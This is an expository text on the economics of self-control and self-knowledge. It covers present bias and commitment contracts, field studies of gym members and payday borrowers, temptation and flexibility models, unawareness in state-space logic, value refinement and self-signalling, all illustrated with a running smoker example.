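On Monday, the smoker may be able to prevent herself from smoking on Tuesday. If her β̂ is below 0.75, she expects to smoke unless she binds herself. Smoking is worth 0 and binding herself is worth 1.2, so she would pay up to 1.2 on Monday. If the payment is due on Tuesday or later, she discounts it too and would pay up to 2, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If her β̂ is above 0.75, she expects to abstain anyway and would pay nothing, although she needs the commitment just as much.

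The smoker's willingness to pay therefore jumps from zero to 1.2 when β̂ falls below 0.75, and stays at 1.2 as β̂ falls further. A smoker who knows her bias exactly would pay the same as one who is somewhat wrong about it.

Real commitments often penalise an option instead of removing it. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* describes CARES, a savings account that returned smokers' money after six months only if they passed a nicotine test. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran the scheme in the Philippines. About one smoker in nine signed up, and smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't.

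With a penalty, an agent who is partly wrong about herself can end up worse off than one who is completely wrong. Suppose the smoker will pay a penalty F some time later if she smokes on Tuesday. To make her abstain, 0.6F must be at least 1.2, so F must be at least 2. If she is offered a contract with a penalty of 1, her response depends on β̂:

| β̂ | What she expects without the contract | What she expects with a penalty of 1 | Her decision | Result |
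|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She abstains | She abstains | Sees no need for it | She smokes |
| 0.7 | She smokes | She abstains | Signs | She smokes and pays 1 |
| 0.6 | She smokes | She smokes and pays 1 | Refuses | She smokes |

Only a smoker whose β̂ lies between two-thirds and three-quarters thinks this contract would change what she does. She is mistaken, because her actual β is 0.6.

In a field experiment reported in *When Commitment Fails*, the economist Anett John offered people on low incomes a savings account in which they set their own instalments and their own penalty for missing them. Average bank savings rose substantially, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money. Clients who scored as more sophisticated were less likely to open an account, but those who did open one tended to choose larger penalties and default less. John's explanation is that partly sophisticated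 people choose penalties too weak to keep them saving.

Uncertainty makes commitment even less attractive, as Strotz suspected. Suppose Tuesday might be dreadful, in which case the smoker's discomfort from abstaining would be 20 instead of 6. If she has bound herself, she loses 12 on a dreadful day and gains 2 on any other. When the chance of a dreadful day is more than one in seven, she is better off not binding herself, even if she is certain that she will otherwise smoke.

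Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, prove a more general version for people deciding whether to exercise. In one of their examples, the cost of a gym visit is equally likely to take any value in a range and exceeds the benefit at least one time in five, so nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more wants any commitment. They also show that when uncertainty makes a penalty contract unattractive, people who believe they are more biased like it even less, because they expect to pay the penalty more often.

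### Temptation as a cost of the moment

In the β–δ model, a person who will resist cake has no reason to pay anyone to take it away. Yet people who are good at resisting cake may still prefer not to have any in the house. Three other models explain this preference by assuming that both sides of the conflict are present at the same time.

In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed a model of the conflict between present and future selves. They treat a person as a small organisation, with a farsighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom exists for one period and cares only about that period. The planner is roughly like an owner whose employees don't share his aims. He can change what a doer enjoys, for example by making it feel guilty about overspending, or impose a rule that limits what it may do, such as a ban on borrowing. Guilt leaves room for exceptions but is unpleasant,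 whereas a rule is easier to enforce but fits unusual circumstances badly.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) gave the cost of resisting an exact form, which Borah and Garg (2022), in *Reference-dependent self-control*, set out alongside its successors. The agent has two utility functions. Her commitment utility u ranks options as she would if she could settle the matter in advance, and her temptation utility v measures how strongly each option pulls at her. The value of choosing x from a menu is

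u(x) − [highest v on the menu − v(x)]

The bracket is the cost of self-control, which is greater the more tempting the thing she turns down. Suppose u is 2 for abstaining and 0 for smoking, while v is 0 for abstaining and 1.5 for smoking. If there are cigarettes in the house, abstaining is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is better than 0, so she abstains. If there are none, abstaining is worth the full 2. She would pay up to 1.5 to be rid of cigarettes that she was never going to smoke. (A person who is unsure what she will want may have the opposite preference, for a longer menu.)

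The highest v on the menu is the same whatever she picks, so she always picks the option with the highest u + v. Because that sum is a single utility function, her choices from each menu look like those of a standard agent, just as they would if she weighed pleasure against health with fixed weights. An observer could detect the conflict only from her choices between menus.

Séverine Toussaert tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2018. People worked on a tedious task, and the temptation was to read a story instead. She asked them whether they wanted access to the story, then randomly gave some of them access against their wishes. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the option even though they expected to resist it, and almost all of those who got it did resist. The β–δ model doesn't account for this preference.

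Other behaviour doesn't fit Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Borah and Garg discuss an experiment by Sharpe, Staelin and Huber with soft drinks of 16, 21 and 32 ounces. Of the people who chose 32 ounces when a 44-ounce drink was also on offer, 28 per cent had chosen 21 ounces when it wasn't. Of those who chose 16 ounces when a 12-ounce drink was on offer, 23 per cent had chosen 21 ounces when it wasn't. An agent who maximises u + v would never make either switch.

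In one later variant, each extra unit of restraint is harder than the last, which can explain the first group. When a 44-ounce drink is available, the agent already needs restraint to get down to 32 ounces, so going down to 21 is harder. The variant can't explain the second group, because adding a smaller drink doesn't change which option is most tempting. Borah and Garg propose instead that the agent rules out the options that look worst by her own standards, then takes the most tempting one left. Her standards shift with the best and worst options on the menu. But these choices may not be evidence about self-control at all, because people who dislike taking the largest or smallest size on any list would choose in much the same way.

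Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's dual-self model (2006) has a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves who care only about the present. The long-run self can alter what the short-run self wants, but doing so is costly. In the simplest version, the long-run self adds up, over all periods and with ordinary discounting,

u(a) − γ × [highest u available now − u(a)]

where u(a) is the immediate utility of action a, and γ is the cost of each unit of present pleasure that the short-run self gives up. For the smoker, abstaining has an immediate utility of −6 and smoking has 0. Counting the later benefits, abstaining is worth 8 − 6 − 6γ, so she abstains if γ is below one-third.

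In the β–δ model, she abstains if at least 0.75 of the later benefit survives the markdown, which is the value of 1/(1 + γ) when γ is ⅓. For this decision, 1/(1 + γ) plays the same role as β, so no one could tell the two models apart from a record of which days she smoked. The models differ over commitment. If γ is 0.2, she abstains, but doing so takes 1.2 in effort, and she would give up as much as 1.2 to avoid the struggle.

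Fudenberg and Levine's version gives a theorist less freedom than Gul and Pesendorfer's because it derives temptation from the immediate utilities already in the model. If self-control gets increasingly difficult as the agent exerts more of it, the model can also explain why people trying to remember a long number are more likely to choose cake over fruit.

In these models as first stated, the planner, the long-run self and Gul and Pesendorfer's agent all know what will tempt them and how much. None of the models includes β̂, so a theorist who wants to represent someone who mispredicts their own temptations has to add the mistake separately.

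### Gym members and payday borrowers

Gym memberships provide the best-known field evidence that people misjudge their future selves. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass cost $10 per visit, and so gave up about $600 each in savings over their membership.

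A sophisticated member might choose the flat fee deliberately, because it makes every visit free, which encourages her to go. But members on monthly contracts were 17 per cent more likely to stay for over a year than those on annual contracts, even though they had paid more for the right to cancel at any time. Someone who always expects to cancel next month would behave this way. DellaVigna and Malmendier thought the leading explanations were overconfidence about self-control and about future efficiency, but they couldn't fully separate the two with their data.

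Carrera and colleagues tried to measure β and β̂ directly, with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked members how often they would visit in the next four weeks, with no payment and with payments of $1 to $12 a visit. They also asked how much each payment scheme was worth to the members. Then they randomly assigned payments to some members and counted visits.

The members expected to go 11.5 times without payment, and went 7.2 times. With $7 a visit, they expected to go 17.7 times and went 13.3 times. This gap is evidence about how far β̂ lies above β. To find β̂, the researchers also needed to know how much members wanted to change their own behaviour, which they inferred from how much members would pay for a higher payment per visit. Suppose a member expects to go 8 times. If she thinks she has no self-control problem, a 10-cent rise in the payment per visit is worth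 about 80 cents to her. If she would pay more than that, she must value the push it gives her future self. Members valued this push at an average of $1.78 for each extra visit, excluding the smallest payment, which people seemed to like for its own sake.

From these answers, Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55 and an average β̂ of 0.84. The members expected to discount the future by 16 per cent but discounted it by 45 per cent, so they recognised about a third of their bias. This estimate assumes that they knew how burdensome their visits would be. If they forgot how busy they would be, some of their optimism came from that rather than from underestimating their present bias.

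In the first round of the experiment, half the members saw a graph of their visits over the past twenty weeks, but their forecasts didn't change. In later rounds, the researchers also had them work out their weekly average from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. This lowered the average β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78.

Payday borrowers seem to predict their own behaviour much better. Payday loans are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday, and many borrowers take out another soon after repaying. Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman extended the method from the gym study to customers of a large American lender. On average, the borrowers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70 per cent, and 74 per cent of those with no incentive to stop borrowed again. The least experienced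 quarter were too optimistic about avoiding another loan, but the other three-quarters were right on average. The 103 experts whom the researchers asked to guess the result had expected far more optimism.

The borrowers would also pay a premium for a reward for staying out of debt, which implies that they knew they were present-biased. They kept borrowing anyway, like the smoker who knows she will give in and does. Experience alone probably doesn't explain why they forecast better than the gym members, who also had past behavior to learn from. But a borrower pays a fee each time, and she may remember that better than a morning when she skipped the gym.

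### Why demand for commitment is a poor measure

Asking people for forecasts and prices is laborious, so for a long time economists relied on a simpler sign of self-awareness, the desire to restrict one's own options. O'Donoghue and Rabin argued that only sophisticated people, who foresee their lapses, would want such restrictions, so alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs were evidence that some people are sophisticated. Ten years later, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) reviewed the research in *Commitment Contracts* and saw growing evidence that people want commitment and that it changes their behavior.

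Carrera and colleagues' results make this sign hard to trust. They offered the gym members a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The conditional payment can never be worth more money, so the usual reason for choosing it would be to force oneself to exercise. Sixty-four per cent chose the 8-visit contract, 49 per cent the 12-visit contract and 32 per cent the 16-visit one.

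But the researchers also offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if the member went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent took it. Nearly half of those who chose a contract to go more often also chose the one to go less often at the same threshold. No level of present bias could make a person want both. Some members probably misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have liked saying yes to an offer. Few of them were careless, since only 3.5 per cent failed an attention test, and they did better at arithmetic than the general population.

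Errors of this kind inflate demand even if they are random. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of picking the wrong option, 14 per cent will take it, and most of them won't want it.

Whether members took a contract to exercise more was largely unrelated to their estimated β or β̂. When Carrera and colleagues made members more aware of their bias, the share who took such a contract fell by 8 percentage points, but the amount they would pay to change their behaviour rose. Their model predicts this pattern when costs are uncertain and people make some mistakes.

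People may also commit themselves in advance for reasons other than doubting their willpower. In the laboratory experiments in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants often committed in advance to an option with a larger reward that required effort or waiting. The hypothesis that they did this to increase their motivation fit their choices better than the hypothesis that they expected their willpower to fail.

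The gym contracts raised attendance. The 12-visit contract added 3.5 visits among members who wanted it, and about 4 among members who had turned it down but were randomly given it. But 35 per cent of the members who took a contract missed their target and lost the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the 12-visit contract left members who took it worse off by an average of $18.69, and that offering everyone a payment for each visit would do more good for the same increase in exercise. These estimates, unlike the finding that people signed up for opposite contracts, depend on the β–δ model being right about gym members.

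## Tastes the agent does not yet know

Some people are aware that they don't yet know what they will want, whereas a person with present bias may know exactly what will tempt her. For example, a woman who books a restaurant for a dinner three months away may have no idea whether she will want fish or steak that night, so she has a good reason to choose one that serves both.

### Keeping options open

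Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, used this reason to model uncertainty about one's own tastes. His agent chooses a menu now and an option from it later. She never prefers a menu with fewer options, and she may prefer two menus combined to either of them alone, which she would never do if she knew her future taste. If she knew she would want fish, for example, a menu of fish and steak would be worth the same to her as a menu of fish. So if she prefers the menu with both dishes to each dish alone, an observer can infer that she is unsure which she will want.

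Kreps proved that if an agent's preferences over menus meet some weak conditions, she chooses as if she had a list of possible tastes and valued each menu x at

V(x) = the sum, over all tastes s on the list, of the highest U(b, s) among the options b in x

where U(b, s) is the utility of option b if she turns out to have taste s. Suppose the woman has two possible tastes. With one, fish is worth 10 to her and steak 4. With the other, fish is worth 3 and steak 8. A menu of fish alone scores 10 + 3 = 13, and steak alone scores 4 + 8 = 12. A menu with both scores 10 + 8 = 18, because she can wait and order whichever she wants. If pasta is worth 6 to her either way, adding it to the fish menu raises the score from 13 to 16, but adding it to the menu with both dishes is worth nothing because she would never order it.

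The formula has no separate probabilities. A taste may get large numbers because the agent thinks it likely or because she would feel strongly about it, and we can't tell which from her choices between menus.

### Recovering the list

A theorist who wants to treat the list as part of the agent's self-model has a more serious problem, which is that different lists can fit the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of an agent who prefers longer menus to shorter ones and cares about nothing else. Tastes A, B and C would produce this preference, and so would tastes D, E and F:

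| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A menu with one, two or three dishes scores 4, 5 or 6 under tastes A to C, and 3, 5 or 6 under tastes D to F. Both sets of tastes rank menus by number of dishes, even though they have no taste in common.

Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers fish, or a coin toss between steak and pasta. The restaurant then adds a coin toss between fish and steak. If the agent's tastes are A to C, the menu scores 5 with or without the addition. If they are D to F, the addition raises the score from 4.5 to 5, because with taste E she would rather toss for fish or steak than have either of the original items. We can therefore tell the two lists apart by whether she values the extra lottery.

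They proved that when menus contain lotteries, essentially only one list of tastes fits the agent's choices, provided that each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. Such a list exists if the agent doesn't care whether she may toss a coin to choose among the items on a menu, given some standard technical conditions. Some tastes on the list may count against a menu, which allows for agents who prefer smaller menus because they fear temptation. The theorist is much better off here than when he attributes simultaneous motives to an agent, because he can't add a taste whenever she does something surprising.

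The list of possible tastes still doesn't come with probabilities. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, recover the probabilities by also looking at what the agent later picks from the menu. Their method can also reveal tastes that she didn't foresee. For example, a woman who doesn't care whether pasta is on the menu, but then orders it one night in five, has overlooked her taste for it.

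Kreps later suggested that his model could also describe people who can't foresee what will happen to them. A woman who moves abroad can't list everything that might happen to her, but she may have some idea of how good or bad she could feel about living there. The model uses these possible utilities in place of the events. Dekel and colleagues don't take a position on whether such an agent has failed to foresee anything. She may think through each way she might feel, or she may only choose as if she did.

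### Possibilities that never occur to the agent

A man planning his retirement has never considered that he might miss being interrupted at work, so he couldn't include this in a list of his tastes, and he doesn't feel uncertain about it. Economists call this unawareness, and it is hard to represent in their usual model of knowledge.

That model starts with a set of states, each a complete description of how things might be. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. In each state, the agent considers certain states possible, and it knows an event if the event holds in all of them. Theorists usually add two assumptions about self-knowledge. Positive introspection means that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. Negative introspection means that an agent who doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. The diner satisfies negative introspection because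 she knows that she doesn't know whether she will want fish, but the man planning his retirement doesn't satisfy it.

Dropping negative introspection might seem enough to model unawareness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) test this idea in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, using the example of Sherlock Holmes's companion Dr Watson. If a man had broken into the house, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had got in, the cat would have howled. One night there is silence, and Holmes infers that neither got in. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible (a man got in, a dog got in, or neither did). He doesn't know that there was a human intruder. But if there had been one, he would know, and he can't rule out that state. He therefore can't rule out that he knows, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know. He seems to be unaware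 of the possibility of a human intruder.

But Watson is unaware of a human intruder in only one state, the one in which nobody came, so in the model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event. Since Watson is aware that perhaps nobody came, he is also aware of being unaware of a human intruder. Someone might know that he is overlooking something, but he can hardly be aware of exactly what.

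Dekel and colleagues proved that no standard model avoids this kind of trouble. They assume three things about unawareness:

- **Plausibility:** an agent who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it holds, and doesn't know that it doesn't know.
- **KU introspection:** an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- **AU introspection:** an agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

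Suppose the man is unaware that he might miss being interrupted, and call this unawareness U. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of U, so by plausibility he doesn't know that he doesn't know U. But by KU introspection, "he doesn't know U" is true in every state of the model. In a standard model he knows whatever holds in all the states he considers possible, so he knows anything that is true in every state. He must therefore know that he doesn't know U, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to anything else, so in a standard model he can't be unaware of anything.

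If a theorist drops the rule that an agent knows whatever is true in every state, but keeps the rule that it knows whatever follows from what it knows, the proof shows that an agent who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all. The theorist could drop both rules and assume only that an agent who is aware of something knows obvious truths about it, such as "if it happens, it happens". Even then, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

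Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using each state as both the theorist's and the agent's description of how the world might be. If the agent is unaware of something, its descriptions should leave that thing out.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but think it shows less than was claimed. Some states in a model represent situations the theorist wants to describe, while others are there only to represent what the agent considers possible. The arguments for the three assumptions concern the first kind, but the proof applies the assumptions to every state. Fritz and Lederman built a three-state model in which the assumptions hold in the state the theorist wants to describe, and the agent is unaware of something there. In another state, which is merely imagined, the agent knows exactly what it is unaware of. They regard this as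 harmless because that state only helps represent what the agent considers possible.

They also found a new obstacle. Suppose that an agent who is aware of "p and q" must be aware of p and of q, and that an agent who is aware of "not p" must be aware of p. In a standard model, "it will rain" is the same event as "it will rain, and either I will miss my job or I won't". So an agent who is aware of the chance of rain must also be aware of the chance of missing its job, and of any other possibility we could substitute for missing its job.

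Whether this matters depends on what "awareness" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process it. They argue that the condition about "p and q" fails for two of these, so standard models might still represent them. The distinction is also useful for tastes. A smoker who has never noticed that she goes outside for her colleague's company will understand the idea as soon as a friend suggests it. A child who doesn't know what a mortgage is can't yet wonder how he would feel about having one.

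### Several state spaces instead of one

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) avoid the problem by using several state spaces, some of which describe more than others. Suppose the smoker's enjoyment of a break depends on whether she has a craving and whether her colleague is there. The richest space has four states, one for each combination. Of the three poorer spaces, one records only the craving, one records only the colleague, and one records neither. Each state in a richer space corresponds to one state in each poorer space, which the theorist finds by dropping the details that the poorer space does not record.

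If the smoker is unaware that company matters, all the states she considers possible belong to the space that records only the craving. She can wonder whether she will have a craving tomorrow, but not whether her colleague will be there, because none of these states records the colleague's presence. The impossibility proof relied on "she doesn't know that she is unaware of this" being true in every state. Here that statement is true only in the spaces that record the colleague's presence, and is neither true nor false in the others, so she can fail to know it without being unaware of everything. She still knows the obvious truths about cravings. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) lists KU and AU introspection among the properties that hold in models of this kind.

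Economists have started to use such models for preferences. In *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025), people's rankings of possible partners depend on which characteristics they are aware of.

An agent in that model can reason about its own space and poorer ones, but not about richer ones. The smoker could therefore believe that her husband is overlooking something, but not that she herself is.

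### Knowing that something is missing

People often suspect that they don't fully know what they want. *Partial Awareness* (2018) models agents who think there may be properties they are unaware of. Such an agent may care about a property she can't name, like a buyer who prefers one of two similar flats but can't say why. If theorists allowed this without limit, they could explain any odd choice by some unnamed property. *Partial Awareness* therefore considers several assumptions that tie how much an agent values a thing to properties she can articulate.

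An agent can discover that its picture is incomplete when it sees something it can't explain. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent with beliefs about what causes what, including what causes its own utility. It uses the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect the money, some escaped, and the number of snakes rose. The governor couldn't explain the increase, which is how he learned of his mistake. The paper contrasts him with an imaginary tribe that prays every morning to make the sun rise. The tribe has never missed a day, so it has never seen anything that contradicts its belief.

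A smoker who takes every break with the same colleague may think the pleasure comes from nicotine when it really comes from his company. Every break seems to confirm her belief, and she may not discover her mistake until he goes on holiday and she smokes alone.

### Refining one's values

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that suspects its picture of its options is too crude should expect to gain by examining its present values before acting on them. The theorem is modelled on a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that free evidence about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility.

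London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first, each sees only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. This is a coarse representation, because "dividing it" covers several outcomes they haven't distinguished. When they think further, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Giving each the part they want is better for both than an ordinary split.

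In the model, the agent starts with a list of acts and assigns each a utility and a probability. The agent refines an act by dividing it into two versions, using a distinction it hadn't considered before. Beforehand, it can't say what the distinction will be, but it has probabilities for how good the two versions will be. Like the models of menus, London and Mohseni's model uses utilities that the agent can foresee in place of events that it can't.

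They assume what they call the refinement reflection principle:

U₀(A) = the expected value of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂

Here U₀(A) is the present utility of the act, u₁ and u₂ are the utilities the agent will assign to the two versions, and q is the probability it will give to the first version, given that it does A. The principle means that the agent doesn't expect further thought to raise or lower its valuation of the act on average. Another assumption is that the agent sees some chance that one version will prove better than the other.

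By the theorem, refining the agent's best act then has strictly positive expected value. Suppose the best act has a utility of 10, and the agent expects to find two equally likely versions worth 14 and 6. Their average is 10, as the principle requires. But once the agent can tell them apart, it can choose the version worth 14 and gain 4. If the agent has only an even chance of finding this difference, and both versions are otherwise worth 10, the expected gain is 2. The proof generalises this example using the fact that the better of two unequal versions is always worth more than a weighted average of both.

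The paper is inconsistent about how the agent compares acts. When London and Mohseni set up the model, they multiply each act's utility by its probability, but their theorem and its proof compare utilities alone. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to choose the act worth 10 and an alternative worth 8. Multiplying by probability gives scores of 5 and 4. After refinement, the version worth 14 has a probability of only ¼ and scores 3.5, below the alternative's 4, so the agent would choose the alternative. The theorem therefore holds only if the agent ranks acts by utility alone. This is also the sensible way to choose, because being likely to do something isn't a reason to do it.

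Refinement can also help when motives conflict. Suppose the smoker realises she could stop smoking and still go outside with her colleague. If his company supplies 7 of the 10 points of pleasure she gets from carrying on, this option scores 7 for pleasure and 10 for health. With a weight of 0.7 on pleasure, it is worth 7.9 and carrying on is worth 7, so she now stops, although her motives still conflict.

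Refinement might reveal a version that is better on every value. The agent could then choose that version without weighing the values against each other, and Levi's rule would allow no other option. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability, but they do so by assuming that the agent's beliefs already allow for it.

They also claim that two people who are bargaining can both expect to gain by refining what they are dividing. Their proof assumes that neither party does worse under Nash's bargaining solution when more agreements become possible. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky showed in 1975 that this assumption is false in general, so the claim needs a different proof.

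### When refining pays

The main theorem doesn't account for the time that thinking takes. London and Mohseni also prove a version in which each refinement lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount and brings a smaller expected gain than the last. The agent should then keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the fixed loss. If successive refinements bring expected gains of 4, 2 and 1, and the loss is 1.5 each time, the agent should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 3.

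Gains don't always shrink in this way, because a distinction may be useless until the agent draws another. Suppose the first refinement brings nothing, the second brings 4, and each takes effort worth 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead will never start, although refining twice would leave it 2 better off. The agent also has to know what to expect from each refinement, which is hard when it doesn't yet know what it is overlooking. Simon's house seller has a similar problem, since he would need to know the distribution of future offers.

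The reflection principle rules out predictable changes of value. Suppose a woman values a holiday at 10 but expects that, if she thinks about it, she will find two equally likely versions worth 9 and 3. Thinking about it would then seem to leave her 1 worse off, since the better version is worth only 9. By the reflection principle, she should already value the holiday at 6, so thinking about it gains her 3. Lowering her valuation now is reasonable if thinking shows her what she already cares about. If she knows that she finds fault with any plan she dwells on, she has less reason to adopt her later valuation now.

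London and Mohseni restrict their results to cases where the agent spells out commitments it already has, and exclude experiences that transform its preferences. People may find it hard to tell the two kinds of case apart. For example, a man who comes to love opera after ten evenings of it may not know whether he discovered a taste he already had or acquired a new one.

The gain is also only what the agent expects it to be. The gym members studied by Carrera and colleagues overestimated how often they would go, and a person could be just as wrong about what she will find by examining her values.

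Finally, the agent must be able to choose the better version. Suppose an evening out is worth 14 if a friend comes and 6 if he doesn't, with equal chances, and staying in is worth 8. The agent can't decide whether the friend comes, even after noticing that the evening depends on him, so going out is still worth 10. If the agent can find out beforehand whether he is coming, it can go out when he is and stay in when he isn't, for an average of 11. That gain of 1 comes from learning about the world, which Good's theorem already covers.

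Present bias can also take away this freedom. Suppose the smoker divides "cutting down" into smoking only at weddings, worth 14, and smoking whenever she is under stress, worth 6. If she will smoke under stress even when she plans to smoke only at weddings, the better version isn't available to her. She should then prefer any alternative worth more than 6, unless she can bind herself to the plan.

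## Learning one's motives from one's own actions

The smoker can't tell by introspection how much willpower she has, but each cigarette she refuses is some evidence about it. If she cares how much she has, she has a reason to refuse that is separate from her health. Refusing a single cigarette barely affects her health and won't give her more willpower, but it may let her believe she has plenty.

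*Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View* (Prelec, 2011) compares this motive with one that the sociologist Max Weber attributed to Calvinists. They believed that God had decided before they were born whether they would be saved, and that nothing they did could change the decision. Weber argued that they still lived strictly because good conduct was a sign of having been chosen, so it relieved their fear of damnation.

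Ronit Bodner and Dražen Prelec introduced a formal model of this motive in 1995. They call it self-signalling, which means acting to get good news about oneself, even though the action doesn't cause the thing it is a sign of.

### An actor and an interpreter

The model applies to characteristics, such as willpower, generosity or a tendency to drink too much, that the agent cares about and that affect its actions, but that it can't observe by looking inward. The model divides the agent into two parts. The actor makes choices that depend on the agent's type, which is the true value of the characteristic. The interpreter sees only those choices and infers the type from them. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, describe the type as known to the gut but not to the conscious mind.

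The actor picks the action with the highest total utility:

V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

Here x is an action, θ is a possible type and θ° is the agent's actual type. The first term, u(x, θ°), is outcome utility, which is what the agent would get from x if it had no choice in the matter, as when the smoker has to abstain on a long flight. In the second term, v(θ) is how good it would feel to learn for certain that one's type is θ, and p(θ | x) is the probability that the interpreter gives to θ after seeing x. The symbol Σ means that we multiply these two numbers for each possible type and add up the results. The sum is the diagnostic utility of the action, and λ is the weight it has in the agent's choice. (Strictly, diagnostic utility is the change in this sum from before the action. But the earlier value is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice.)

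In *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010), the actor and the interpreter conflict only over what an action means, whereas Schelling's straight and wayward selves disagree about whether to smoke. The actor wants a good grade, if possible a better one than it deserves, and the interpreter tries to give the correct one.

### Two ways to read a refused cigarette

Suppose the smoker is equally likely to be strong or weak. Believing herself strong is worth 10 to her, believing herself weak is worth 0, and λ is 1. Compared with smoking, abstaining has an outcome utility of +1 if she is strong and −6 if she is weak.

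What she learns from abstaining depends on how she interprets it. If she takes her actions at face value, she assumes that she always does what gives her the most outcome utility. On that assumption, only a strong person abstains and only a weak one smokes, so she takes abstaining as proof that she is strong and smoking as proof that she is weak. If she is weak, abstaining is worth −6 + 10 = 4 and smoking is worth 0, so she abstains and believes she is strong, overlooking that she abstained partly to gain that belief.

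She may instead be fully aware of this motive and allow for it. Then her behaviour and her interpretation of it have to fit together, and neither of the simple possibilities works for the weak type:

- If the weak type always abstained, abstaining would tell her nothing. Her belief in her strength would stay at 0.5, which is worth 5. That is less than the 6 it costs her to abstain, so she would smoke.
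- If the weak type never abstained, abstaining would prove that she was strong. That is worth 10, which is more than 6, so she would abstain.

So the weak type must abstain some of the time, which she will do only if abstaining and smoking are equally good for her. Smoking reveals her as weak and is worth 0. Abstaining is worth −6 + 10p, where p is the probability she assigns to being strong after she abstains. The two are equal when p is 0.6.

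Bayes' rule gives the rest. The strong type always abstains, since that is worth 1 + 6 = 7 to her. If the weak type abstains with probability q, then

p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

and p is 0.6 when q is two-thirds. The weak type abstains two times out of three, and abstaining raises her belief in her strength only from 0.5 to 0.6.

Overall, she ends up with a belief of 0.6 five times in six and a belief of 0 one time in six. The average is 0.5, the same as her starting belief. An agent who fully allows for her motive can't improve her self-image on average, but the motive still makes the weak type abstain much more often than she otherwise would. This hurts the strong type, who could be sure of her strength if weak people never abstained for show, but now has to allow for the chance that she is weak.

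Choices and beliefs could be consistent in one other way. Both types might smoke if the smoker regarded abstaining as a sign of weakness. To exclude this case, Prelec suggests that the interpreter should attribute an action that no type was expected to take to the type that loses least by taking it. Abstaining would then be attributed to the strong type, who prefers it anyway.

Prelec and Bodner think the face-value reading may be closer to how people behave, because people tend to think too highly of themselves. They also describe an opposite error, which they call paranoid self-scrutiny. A strong smoker might abstain because she prefers to, but suspect that she is doing it to impress herself. She would then rate her chance of being strong at 0.6, even though she would be justified in being certain.

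### What a lapse reveals

Self-signalling could explain why people attach so much importance to a single cigarette or slice of cake. John Monterosso and George Ainslie, whom Prelec quotes, imagine an angel who tells a smoker that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse a cigarette. She also has little reason to refuse if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, because refusing is worth the effort only while she is unsure whether she will keep smoking.

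In Prelec's version, the angel has already said either "never" or "forever", but the smoker didn't consciously hear it. Learning that he will never smoke again is worth 2 to him. A cigarette now is worth 1 if the angel said "never" and 3 if the angel said "forever". If he treats smoking as proof that he will smoke forever, he refuses the cigarette in the first case and smokes it in the second. Prelec concludes that the smoker will smoke this cigarette if and only if he is destined to go on smoking.

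This result doesn't follow from the numbers alone. Suppose he already thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he will never smoke again after this cigarette, and he expects to smoke this one whether or not he then quits. He learns nothing from smoking it, so he keeps 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 in diagnostic utility and gets at least 1 from the cigarette. The total is at least 2.4, which is more than the 2 he could get by refusing. He can smoke with a clear conscience because he doesn't regard one cigarette as a sign of whether he will quit, and this attitude is as consistent as the stricter one.

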